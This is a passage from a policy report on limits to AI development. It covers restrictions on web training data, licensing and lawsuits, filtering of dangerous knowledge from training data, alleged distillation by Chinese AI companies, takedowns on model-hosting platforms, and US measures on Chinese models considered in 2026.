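Longpre and colleagues forecast that another 7 to 11 percent of the text from the largest sources would become restricted by April 2025. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) summarises a study of popular sites, which found that rules for AI crawlers surged at first and then grew more slowly, while a small but rising number of sites explicitly allowed them. Many site owners have no rules specific to AI. In the sample examined for *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), 64.1 percent of robots.txt files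 contained only general rules for all crawlers.

Evidence on whether AI crawlers obey these rules is mixed. The same paper cites a test in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the rules as written. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites another test that found only moderate compliance among AI bots, partly because some bots pretended to be others. Publishers have also accused several AI companies of ignoring their rules. Longpre and colleagues suspect that some of these companies obey robots.txt when collecting training data but not when fetching a page to answer a user's question.

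Robots.txt therefore restricts mainly those AI developers with a reputation to protect. *terms.txt* describes it as a preference signal that people expect to function as a licensing system.

### Newcomers and established companies

Judging by the table's figures, little-known developers have an advantage, because site owners can't bar a crawler by name if they haven't heard of it. Cohere faced less than a fifth of the restrictions that OpenAI did. But few newcomers crawl the whole web themselves. Most start from Common Crawl, which site owners bar about as often as they bar Anthropic's crawler, in some cases to stop other companies from training on its archive. Barring Common Crawl also reduces access for academic researchers, who had cited it in more than 10,000 articles by 2024.

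Google has an advantage no newcomer can copy, because hardly any site blocks its search crawler. A site that did would disappear from Google's results. Site owners can separately refuse to let Google train AI on their content, but *terms.txt* reports that Cloudflare believes small sites must choose between allowing AI training and becoming harder to find.

Licensing favours companies with money. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts, more than four times the computing cost of the 70-billion-parameter example run. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp was worth more than $250 million over five years, and that Amazon's with the New York Times was worth $20 million to $25 million a year. A start-up could not afford many such deals, but it may not need them, since nobody has shown that a model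 trained without Reddit or the Wall Street Journal is much worse at most tasks.

Lawsuits have led to larger payments. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, to settle a claim by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement is 116 times the cost of the example run. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but did not have to withdraw any model. An established company could pay for its past copying and keep the benefit, but a similar payment would bankrupt most newcomers.

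The ruling that preceded the settlement also allowed a cheaper way to obtain books. The judge held that Anthropic could lawfully buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans, but objected to the piracy. If buying and scanning a book cost $20, half a million would cost $10 million. That is a large expense for a university group but an ordinary one for a company that can afford the chips. Other courts may disagree with this judge.

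Together, the restrictions on web data probably raise costs for small and law-abiding developers more than they limit the largest ones. They do almost nothing to limit a developer in a country whose courts will not enforce them.

### Old copies and openly licensed text

New restrictions and dataset takedowns do not remove copies that people already have. C4 comes from an April 2019 web crawl, and users have downloaded each of the three audited datasets at least 100,000 times. FineWeb, a filtered version of Common Crawl that Hugging Face released in 2024, contains about 15 trillion tokens, as many as the example run needs.

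A developer who relies on old copies of the web gets no news, software documentation or discussion from after the crawl, and one who crawls today while respecting every restriction gets less news and more company websites. The loss may be smaller than one would estimate from token counts. Longpre and colleagues found that news sites supplied nearly 40 percent of the text from C4's largest sources, while fewer than 1 percent of a sample of ChatGPT conversations concerned news. That comparison is only suggestive, because a model can learn grammar, facts and reasoning from news articles and use them for other tasks.

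A stricter test is to train only on text whose owners permit it. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, code, old books, government documents and transcripts. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters, one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. Both performed about as well as models of similar size and training compute trained on unlicensed text, such as the first two generations of Meta's Llama. The model trained on one trillion tokens did especially well on tests of knowledge and code but worse on everyday common sense, perhaps because few hobby blogs are openly licensed.

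By the 6ND formula, the smaller run took 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which would cost about $86,000 at the November 2026 price. So a total ban on unlicensed web text would not stop a group with a modest budget from training a usable model of 2023 quality. The ban would hinder frontier developers more, because Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, while the Common Pile team had to repeat much of its text to reach two trillion.

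### Narrow and expensive data

Some training data is scarce because people have to make it. Developers pay programmers, doctors and lawyers to write model answers, grade attempts and design practice tasks that software can score. Owners can keep this material from others more easily than web data because they never publish it.

Training data can be stolen or bought. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's CSET, in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), described an April 2026 breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies. Hackers took four terabytes of data, much of it probably suitable for training advanced models. Forbes reported that American firms also sell such data to Chinese developers for about $500 million a year, though Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes the report as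 unconfirmed.

A ban on those sales would be easier to enforce than a ban on crawling because it would apply to a limited number of companies subject to American law, but its effect might not last. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that preparing data is a low-margin business that is easy to enter, so Chinese firms would meet the demand. The essay also points out that Xiaomi and ByteDance have device and video data at least as good as Apple's or Google's. The ban would be harder on smaller Chinese companies without such data.

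### Keeping dangerous subjects out of training

Controls on data may be most useful for small biological models. These models take too little computing power to train for controls on chips to reach them, but some depend on laboratory measurements that few groups can produce. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a proposal in the journal *Science*, would sort biological data into levels by risk and keep nearly all of it open. Researchers would have to prove who they are and work in a secure computing environment to use a narrow class of new data that could help a model predict or design dangerous properties.

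The proposal's main attraction is its modest cost and scope. It cannot recover data already made public, and scientists in other countries would have to adopt similar rules. Open databases also let researchers check one another's work and respond quickly to outbreaks, so making the top level too broad would do real harm.

Developers can also filter their own training data. Others can still train on the same documents, but filtering affects what people can do with the finished model, which matters most when the weights are public. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological threats. They used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents, then a small trained classifier to examine these more closely. The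 filtering added less than 1 percent to the training compute.

The filtered models scored close to random guessing on questions about the removed subject and showed no measurable loss in other abilities. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models that had learned the material and then received safety training. But they could still use dangerous information included in a prompt, so filtering does little if the model can search for the missing documents.

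Filtering had a much weaker effect on a far more capable model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent. Filtering therefore lowered the score by 9.5 points, while the general improvement between the two models raised it by 57.5.

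The difference probably depends on the kind of ability involved. The biology tests mostly covered specialised facts, which a small model is unlikely to work out if they are missing from its training data. Attacking software draws on programming and logical reasoning, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product. Scale may matter too, because a frontier model might reconstruct some missing biology from the ordinary science in its training data. The experiments on models with 6.9 billion parameters cannot rule that out.

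### Why a model's answers are training data

Distillation provides a way around many limits on data, because a developer who lacks good examples can ask a better model to write them. Suppose the better model, the teacher, responds to a prompt x with the tokens y₁ to yₙ. The developer then trains its own model, the student, to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

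Here p is the probability the student gives to each token, given everything before it. Pretraining uses the same calculation on web pages. The teacher's answers can be more useful per token because they are worked solutions to the problems the developer cares about. A stricter form of distillation, which Google researchers introduced in 2015, also copies the probability the teacher gives to every alternative token. Customers of commercial models generally can't see those probabilities, so they train on the text alone.

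CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists other ways to use a strong model to train another: writing new practice material, supplying step-by-step reasoning, cleaning existing datasets and grading the student model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Much of this is ordinary practice. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling the larger ones, and academics distil commercial models for research. The dispute is over companies that distil a model to build a competing product, which the American developers' terms of service forbid.

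### What American companies and agencies allege

Anthropic made the most detailed public accusation in February 2026. It said three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, assumed in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. That assumption gives the following totals for each company.

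| Company | Exchanges | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |

CNAS argues that even a third of the total would be orders of magnitude larger than the 6.4 billion tokens of examples that DeepSeek used to fine-tune its R1 model. An equal third would be about 8 to 21 times as large, so this is an overstatement. DeepSeek's actual share was smaller than its R1 dataset, and Lambert expected that share to have a negligible effect on the company's next model. The other two totals are substantial. Lambert's team used 20 billion tokens of such examples for its Olmo 3 model, and he thinks ten times as many would be reasonable.

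In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made broader accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies allege that the six companies took billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

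Some dates in the advisory are hard to reconcile. The agencies say DeepSeek's campaign ran from late 2024 to mid-2025 and connect it to the V3 and R1 models, which were both released by January 2025. Yet the American models it supposedly drew on include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released in August and September 2025. The agencies may mean later updates of DeepSeek's models. They may also have classified evidence that outsiders can't check.

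In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China repeated the charge in a joint investigation that was mainly about American companies' use of Chinese models. Its third finding is that much of China's "apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". Bot Mutiny reports that the committees based this on the September advisory, so the finding adds political support for the charge but no independent measurement.

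### How the accused and the sceptics reply

China's government rejects the accusations. Its embassy in Washington objected in April to "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies", and in July officials said the country's AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

In a dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science adviser, claimed that the company had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Xia joked that training a frontier model in 15 days deserved a Guinness world record, according to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (*白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).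 Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that some researchers saw no evidence for the charge and pointed to K3's technical innovations.

The timing makes it very unlikely that Fable contributed much to K3. Pretraining a large model takes weeks or months, and fine-tuning has to follow. This argument is weaker if Moonshot added a small number of Fable's answers late in training, or had access before 1 July. Lambert, who has no stake in Moonshot, reached a similar view in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, and thought Fable's answers might help later models instead. The September advisory still repeated the accusation.

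There is better evidence that distillation happens at all. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* cites a study that ranked models by how likely they were to have learned from other models, with Alibaba's Qwen-Max, Z.AI's GLM-4-Plus and DeepSeek-V3 at or near the top. A high ranking does not prove a deliberate campaign, since the web now contains much text written by American models. Together with the companies' own usage records, though, the rankings make a blanket denial hard to believe.

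### How much ability transfers

DeepSeek provided some of the best public data when it trained smaller models on R1's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares these models' scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
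| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came close to its teacher on all three tests. The smallest kept most of the teacher's performance on the easier mathematics test but little on the science test, where guessing alone would score 25 percent. The students were existing Qwen2.5 models that could already answer some mathematics and science questions, so these scores alone do not show how much they gained from R1. When Epoch AI compared them with models that had not been trained on R1's outputs, distillation on only about 4 billion tokens appeared to reduce the pretraining compute needed for a given score by several times on GPQA and by a hundredfold or more on MATH.

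A developer who cares about one narrow skill can therefore gain a lot with few resources. Broad ability is harder to copy. Distilled models tend to be worse at recalling facts, and developers may tune them to well-known tests. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed across a wide range of tasks severalfold, but not tenfold. If the reduction is fourfold, then by the rule of thumb given earlier, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would trail by about 20 months without distillation and 8 months with it. If the guess is right, distillation would be one of the most effective ways to offset chip controls.

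Several model developers think the benefit of distillation is shrinking. Reinforcement learning relies on a model's own attempts at problems, and another model's attempts are a poor substitute. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the American company Zyphra, argues that distilled text mostly gives the model a starting point and that the big gains come afterwards. Lambert agrees and adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. CNAS replies that a strong model can also grade the attempts of the model being trained, which matters for long tasks whose success is hard to judge. Lambert doubts that Chinese companies could afford to use Fable that way.

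Nobody outside the companies can directly measure how much distillation helps them. A proper experiment would train the same large Chinese model twice, with and without distilled data, and CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars even if analysts could get the data. CNAS instead infers a large benefit from the companies' effort, since it would be a "remarkable strategic error" for them to keep distilling without a payoff. But requests to a commercial model cost far less than a cluster of chips, so distillation could be worth paying for even if the gain were fairly small. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up.

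### The White House memo and the pending bill

On 23 April 2026 Kratsios issued a memo accusing foreign entities, mostly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. He promised to share more information with American developers, help them detect distillation and look for ways to punish those responsible, as Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reported. The memo did not create a new offence or penalty. Kratsios conceded that distilled models do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026) disputes this in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.AI's GLM 5.1.

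The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would go further. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously the same week. Its sponsor, the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga, offered a version in June as an amendment to a larger bill. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department 180 days to identify foreign companies that extract the abilities of closed American models without permission. The department would publish their names, and officials would vote on whether to put them on the Entity List. The president could also freeze their American assets.

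The amendment defines extraction partly by the model owner's terms of service, so a private company could decide which uses of its product expose a foreign customer to sanctions. The definition also covers any foreign entity that attempts extraction, so it could apply to a start-up in Paris as well as a company in Beijing. An American start-up that broke the same terms would risk only a contract dispute. Training that the owner permits is exempt, but an owner has little reason to give a competitor permission.

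Adding companies to the Entity List might also achieve less than supporters hope. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, is already on the list, yet the September advisory accuses it of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. The list restricts what companies can buy from exporters, but it does not by itself stop them from sending questions to a chatbot.

Distillation is hard to detect because the requests look much like ordinary ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compares the search to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack", in WYSU's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026), but thinks that sharing information between companies would help. Toner warns that aggressive measures would also block legitimate customers. A developer could avoid most of the problem by offering its best model only to selected customers or inside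 its own products, but it would lose much of its business.

Even blocking requests to American models would not prevent all distillation. Once one company has distilled an American model and released the weights of its own model, others can train their models on its outputs without sending any requests to the United States.

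## Restricting the hosting of code and models

People who distil, fine-tune or run someone else's open-weight model usually download it from a hosting platform such as Hugging Face, and they get much of the software they need from GitHub. These sites are tempting places to restrict AI development because a government could send an order to a few companies instead of searching data centres or following chips through Malaysia.

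### The argument for limiting hosts

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Most developers rely on code and weights that other people have shared.
2. A few platforms distribute most of this material.
3. Those platforms obey the law.
4. Limits on hosting would therefore reduce the number of people who can train a capable model.

Developers rely on one another's work. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. They describe a growing layer of intermediaries who fine-tune other people's models, compress them to run on cheaper hardware or repackage them. One such group, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4 percent of downloads of models created in the last year of the data, while DeepSeek's own account made up 9.6 percent.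 Code is also widely shared. Developers were reportedly downloading Transformers, Hugging Face's free library for loading and training models, more than 4 million times a month in 2023 (Gorwa and Veale, 2024, *Moderating model marketplaces*).

The evidence that a few platforms distribute most of this material is good but incomplete. Longpre and colleagues call Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million open-weight models, the primary global platform for them. About half of all downloads were of 2,875 models, so an official who wanted to restrict the important ones would have a fairly short list. But these figures come from Hugging Face's own records, so they can't show how many people get their models elsewhere. More developers are also behind the popular models now, and those outside the top 20 have increased their share of downloads from about 20 percent to more than 50 percent.

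Most of the platforms are within reach of American law. Of the 11 that Gorwa and Veale listed in November 2023, nine were based wholly or partly in the United States. Another, a peer-to-peer network where users send files directly to one another, had no known base. The list included no platform in mainland China, but Alibaba has run ModelScope there since 2022, and an American order would not bind it.

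Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if people cannot easily get a file elsewhere when the main platforms refuse to provide it. Most of the evidence about takedowns concerns this missing premise.

### What a downloaded model saves

The 6ND formula shows how much a developer gains by starting from a finished model. Suppose a small company wants to adapt a 70-billion-parameter model to its own field and has 100 million tokens of good examples. Fine-tuning the model on those examples takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8, or 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP.

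| | Pretraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 15 trillion | 100 million |
| FLOP | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.2 × 10^19 |
| H100-hours | 4.4 million | 29 |
| Rental cost at $2.95 an hour | $12.9 million | $86 |

Fine-tuning takes 150,000 times less compute. The actual cost would be higher, because the company has to prepare the examples and will probably need several attempts, but a hundred attempts would still cost less than $9,000.

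Memory is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Standard training software keeps about 16 bytes for every parameter, or 1.12 terabytes for this model. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the company would need at least 14, and in practice two eight-chip servers. Those 16 chips would finish in about two hours. Many developers avoid even this expense by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on, called an adapter, which takes far fewer chips.

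The weights are also easy to obtain. At two bytes per parameter, they take up 140 gigabytes, which a fast home connection can download in about 20 minutes. The largest open-weight models are harder to download and run. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each its weights would take up 2.8 terabytes and take about six hours to download. Just holding them in memory would require 35 H100s.

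An effective hosting limit would raise the cost of building a specialised 70-billion-parameter model from hundreds of dollars to millions. That would stop most small groups from building one, but not states or frontier companies.

### The tools available

Gating is the mildest restriction. The developer uploads the weights but must approve each person before they can download them. In comments to a US government agency, Hugging Face recommended gating as a way to let a wide range of researchers examine a model without giving it to everyone. Gating works only if every approved person keeps the files private.

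Platforms can also refuse users in particular countries. In 2019 GitHub restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with US sanctions, and in 2021 it obtained a Treasury licence to restore full service in Iran. Users can get around a simple regional block with software that hides their location, or through a mirror, a copy of the site on another server. Chinese censors have blocked Hugging Face since 2023, yet models made by Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of the site's downloads of new models in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8 percent for American developers. This is evidence that developers can get around a regional block, but weaker evidence that every block must fail, because Beijing may not have tried hard to keep its AI companies off the site.

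Restrictions by nationality can do more damage than intended. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, access to its two most capable models. Khawam reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers. The next day, according to Lawfare, Z.AI released GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone could download and use under a permissive licence.

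Anthropic had customer accounts to check, but a site that lets strangers download files would have to start verifying identities. An essay in Just Security argues that this would destroy the core of open access. US export law has so far avoided the problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that even the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule excluded weights that their developers had published. The National Security Policy Center (2025) wants policymakers to find ways to regulate transfers of weights, but it concedes that it is nearly impossible to show what a recipient of code or weights intends to do with them.

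A takedown removes a file after a complaint or a government order. Host liability goes further by making the platform pay for harm. Hosts are generally liable for user uploads only if they fail to remove unlawful material after learning about it. Gorwa and Veale explain why models fit badly into this system. A model can memorise parts of its training data (GPT-J, an open model from 2021, memorised at least 1 percent), so a platform that hosts the model may in effect be hosting that text. A general-purpose model is also a tool, and any harm it does depends on later uses the host never sees.

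European law leaves hosts in an uncertain position. The heaviest duties in the EU's Digital Services Act apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, while GitHub reported 11 to 12 million in 2023. Gorwa and Veale conclude that the AI Act does not treat hosting platforms as developers or users of AI, although a separate product safety law lets regulators order them to remove models. If a government made hosts broadly liable, they would probably remove far more than it asked them to. A host earns little or nothing from a free download, and checking what a model can do is expensive, so deleting anything doubtful would be the safest choice.

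### What happened when platforms removed things

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from a forum notorious for far-right abuse. Kilcher used the model, GPT-4chan, to post more than 30,000 messages on the forum and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The platform had no content policy that covered the case. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, first proposed to keep the model online with stronger warnings but disable the features that let visitors try it in a browser. The staff later blocked all access.

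Gorwa and Veale describe how Hugging Face then developed rules. Its August 2022 policy set guidelines for comments, but for models it only invited public discussion. By mid-2023, a long list of restricted content applied to both. Taking down GPT-4chan ended one-click access for curious visitors, but anyone willing to search could still download it from the Internet Archive or as a torrent, a peer-to-peer download that needs no central host.

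In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gated the weights, giving them only to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later, someone posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan. Meta asked GitHub and Hugging Face to remove copies and a tool for downloading them, but the weights kept circulating. In March, a Stanford team fine-tuned the smallest version to follow instructions for less than $600, and volunteers got it to run on laptops. In July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

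A dispute over cryptocurrency software shows how far a platform will go to obey the law. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments. GitHub took down its source code and suspended its developers' accounts. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, soon republished the code on GitHub itself. In September the Treasury clarified that Americans could lawfully copy and discuss it, and GitHub restored the original pages. GitHub had thus removed more than the sanctions required, and the code had stayed available anyway. (Whether publishing code or weights counts as protected speech is a separate question, which the history of cryptography helps to answer.)

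Civitai, a platform for image-generation models, banned models made to generate images of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new laws against non-consensual sexual imagery. Two months later the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face, which already restricted sexual content made without the consent of the people it shows. The users were able to move the models to another large American platform with a similar rule, without needing a hidden network or a foreign host.

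These cases support the premise that platforms obey governments and powerful business partners, but count against the assumption that removing a file from one site makes it hard to get. None of them shows how many people gave up trying to get the file. A takedown can fail to stop determined users and still greatly reduce the total number. These four well-known episodes are also not a fair sample, because a removal that nobody resisted would have attracted little attention.

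### When blocking changes behaviour

Research on film piracy provides better measurements. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) studied three rounds of court-ordered blocking in the United Kingdom. It compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all, before and after each block. Anything that affected everyone, such as a popular new film, should change both groups' behaviour, so if the heavy users changed more, the block was probably the reason.

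When internet providers blocked a single site, The Pirate Bay, in 2012, its users visited other pirate sites and services that disguise a user's location rather than turning to legal services. When providers blocked 53 sites at once in 2014, the affected users pirated less and used paid legal services 7 to 12 percent more. A block on 19 sites in 2013 had similar results.

Germany's experience matches the British result for a single site. Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018), in *Catch Me If You Can*, studied the sudden closure in 2011 of kino.to, then a leading site for pirated films, and compared browsing in Germany with that in other countries. The closure did little to reduce piracy because users quickly switched to other sites. It also split the market among many more sites, which would have made the next closure harder.

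Blocking can therefore work when it covers most of the alternatives and the users are casual. If Hugging Face, GitHub and the main cloud companies all removed a model together, they would probably deter many hobbyists from downloading it. But the piracy results probably overstate the effect on serious developers. Film viewers want something new every week and can pay a few pounds for a legal substitute, whereas a developer needs to obtain a model only once and may have no substitute that costs less than pretraining.

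### Stopping a first release and recalling a copy

The number of people who already have a file makes an enormous difference. Suppose that n people have downloaded some weights and each would share them again after a takedown with probability p. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is

P(no new copy) = (1 − p)^n

With p at just 1 percent, the results are as follows.

| People with a copy | Chance that none of them shares it again |
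|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

Real people do not decide independently, and some copies would be hard to find, but the calculation explains why a company can keep a secret among a few employees, while restricting a model to several hundred researchers is risky and recalling a popular one has no realistic chance of working. Hugging Face says platforms can drastically reduce a model's availability by adding warnings, restricting access, steering users towards safer models or removing it, but that models shared by torrent require other measures. Some developers use torrents from the start, as xAI did when it released the weights of its Grok model in 2024.

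Preventing a first release is much more promising, but only a government with authority over the developer can do it. The US government could order an American company to keep its weights private, but it has no such power over Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.AI. The Chinese government does, and *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that it is considering export controls on the weights of its companies' most advanced models. Such controls could restrict American access to future Chinese models more effectively than any order to an American platform.

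Even a successful restriction may work only until another developer releases something similar. Hugging Face told the US agency that a comparable open model had followed every recent prominent closed one. If so, the benefit of keeping a model private depends on how far open-weight models trail the frontier.

### The measures Washington considered in 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and released its weights on 27 July. K3 scored near the top of industry tests and was far cheaper to use than comparable American models. American officials soon began discussing whether to keep such models out of the country.

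Trump administration officials had discussed a ban before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes four proposals from 2025. Officials who opposed new regulation blocked all of them, but some of those officials had left by the summer of 2026, and a ban was gaining support again. The table lists these proposals and later ones.

| Measure | Who would have to act | Status by late 2026 |
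|---|---|---|
| Add Chinese AI developers to the Entity List | Companies that deal with them | Shelved in 2025, then reconsidered |
| Make hosts guarantee the security of Chinese models and accept liability for breaches | American companies that host the models | Shelved in 2025, then reconsidered |
| Publish a security advisory | Nobody, though it would discourage use | Shelved in 2025 |
| Use supply-chain powers against Chinese open models | American companies that use them | Drafted and shelved in 2025 |
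| Remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems | The Pentagon | Law since December 2025 |
| Extend the bans to more models, agencies and contractors | Federal agencies and their suppliers | Several bills pending |
| Disclose the use of Chinese models | American companies that use them | Under discussion |

The Entity List controls exports, and Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls its use against imported models "puzzling". One of Axios' sources believed listing a company would effectively cut off Americans' access to its models unless they had a licence. But Hugging Face openly ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers in July 2026, when the model's developer, Z.AI, was already on the list. A listing alone evidently doesn't stop Americans from using a published model, although it may deter cautious companies.

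The liability order would have been much stricter. No host can guarantee that a model is secure, because researchers do not yet know how to rule out hidden flaws in a model's weights. Senator Tom Cotton, who favours restrictions, acknowledged in a letter to the Commerce Secretary that auditing such models "produces limited assurances", and for this reason he wanted to ban government contractors from using them (Cotton, 2026). Most American hosts would probably have removed the models. Their customers could still have downloaded the same files from ModelScope, without an American company in between to keep the data in the United States.

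Industry opposed broad restrictions. According to Sharma, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter defending open models. OpenAI, Google and Amazon also signed. Anthropic, which did not sign, opposes a blanket ban on open-weight models but supports safety tests for all sufficiently capable models and measures against distillation by Chinese companies. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Their commercial interest is a fair reason for suspicion, and one of Axios' sources said leading AI companies or their allies proposed a ban every few months. But the accusation is less convincing for OpenAI now that it has signed the letter, and a rule that benefits a company can still be justified.

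The White House has so far not restricted published models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the administration's voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. In November the Treasury and the White House science office discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes the plan as a way to discourage the use of these models without angering industry or Beijing. Airbnb responded that it uses only a few Chinese models, all through American service providers that keep its data separate.

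### Limits on what the government buys

As Sharma points out, every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through the government's own purchases, partly because a ban on downloads might be unlawful. Purchasing rules are also easier to enforce, since a supplier has to sign a contract and can lose it.

Several bills would extend existing restrictions. The No Adversarial AI Act would stop federal agencies from buying or using models from companies tied to China and other adversaries without special approval, MeriTalk reports. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two broader proposals. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in October 2026, would also cover software built on a restricted model, so an American company could lose federal customers over a component it had downloaded for free. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill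 would bar the Pentagon from using models from ten Chinese companies and "derivative models" that others make from them by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging.

Without the rule on derivatives, anyone could evade the restriction by renaming a Chinese model. But the rule needs a reliable record of where each model came from. Longpre and colleagues had to pay trained annotators to trace which models the 2,875 most popular ones were built from, because the information on Hugging Face was often missing. Nobody has done the same for the other two million models. Contractors would mostly have to rely on what their suppliers told them, much as chip sellers rely on what buyers declare.

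The House committees whose joint investigation endorsed the distillation charges in November 2026 also called for limits on purchases. Their chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, opened the investigation in April, claiming that American companies' use of Chinese models threatens critical infrastructure (House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026)). They studied Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The main items among the report's 12 recommendations, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The committees also want a standard for documenting a model's origin, an "AI bill of materials" that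 lists the models inside a product, and systematic testing.

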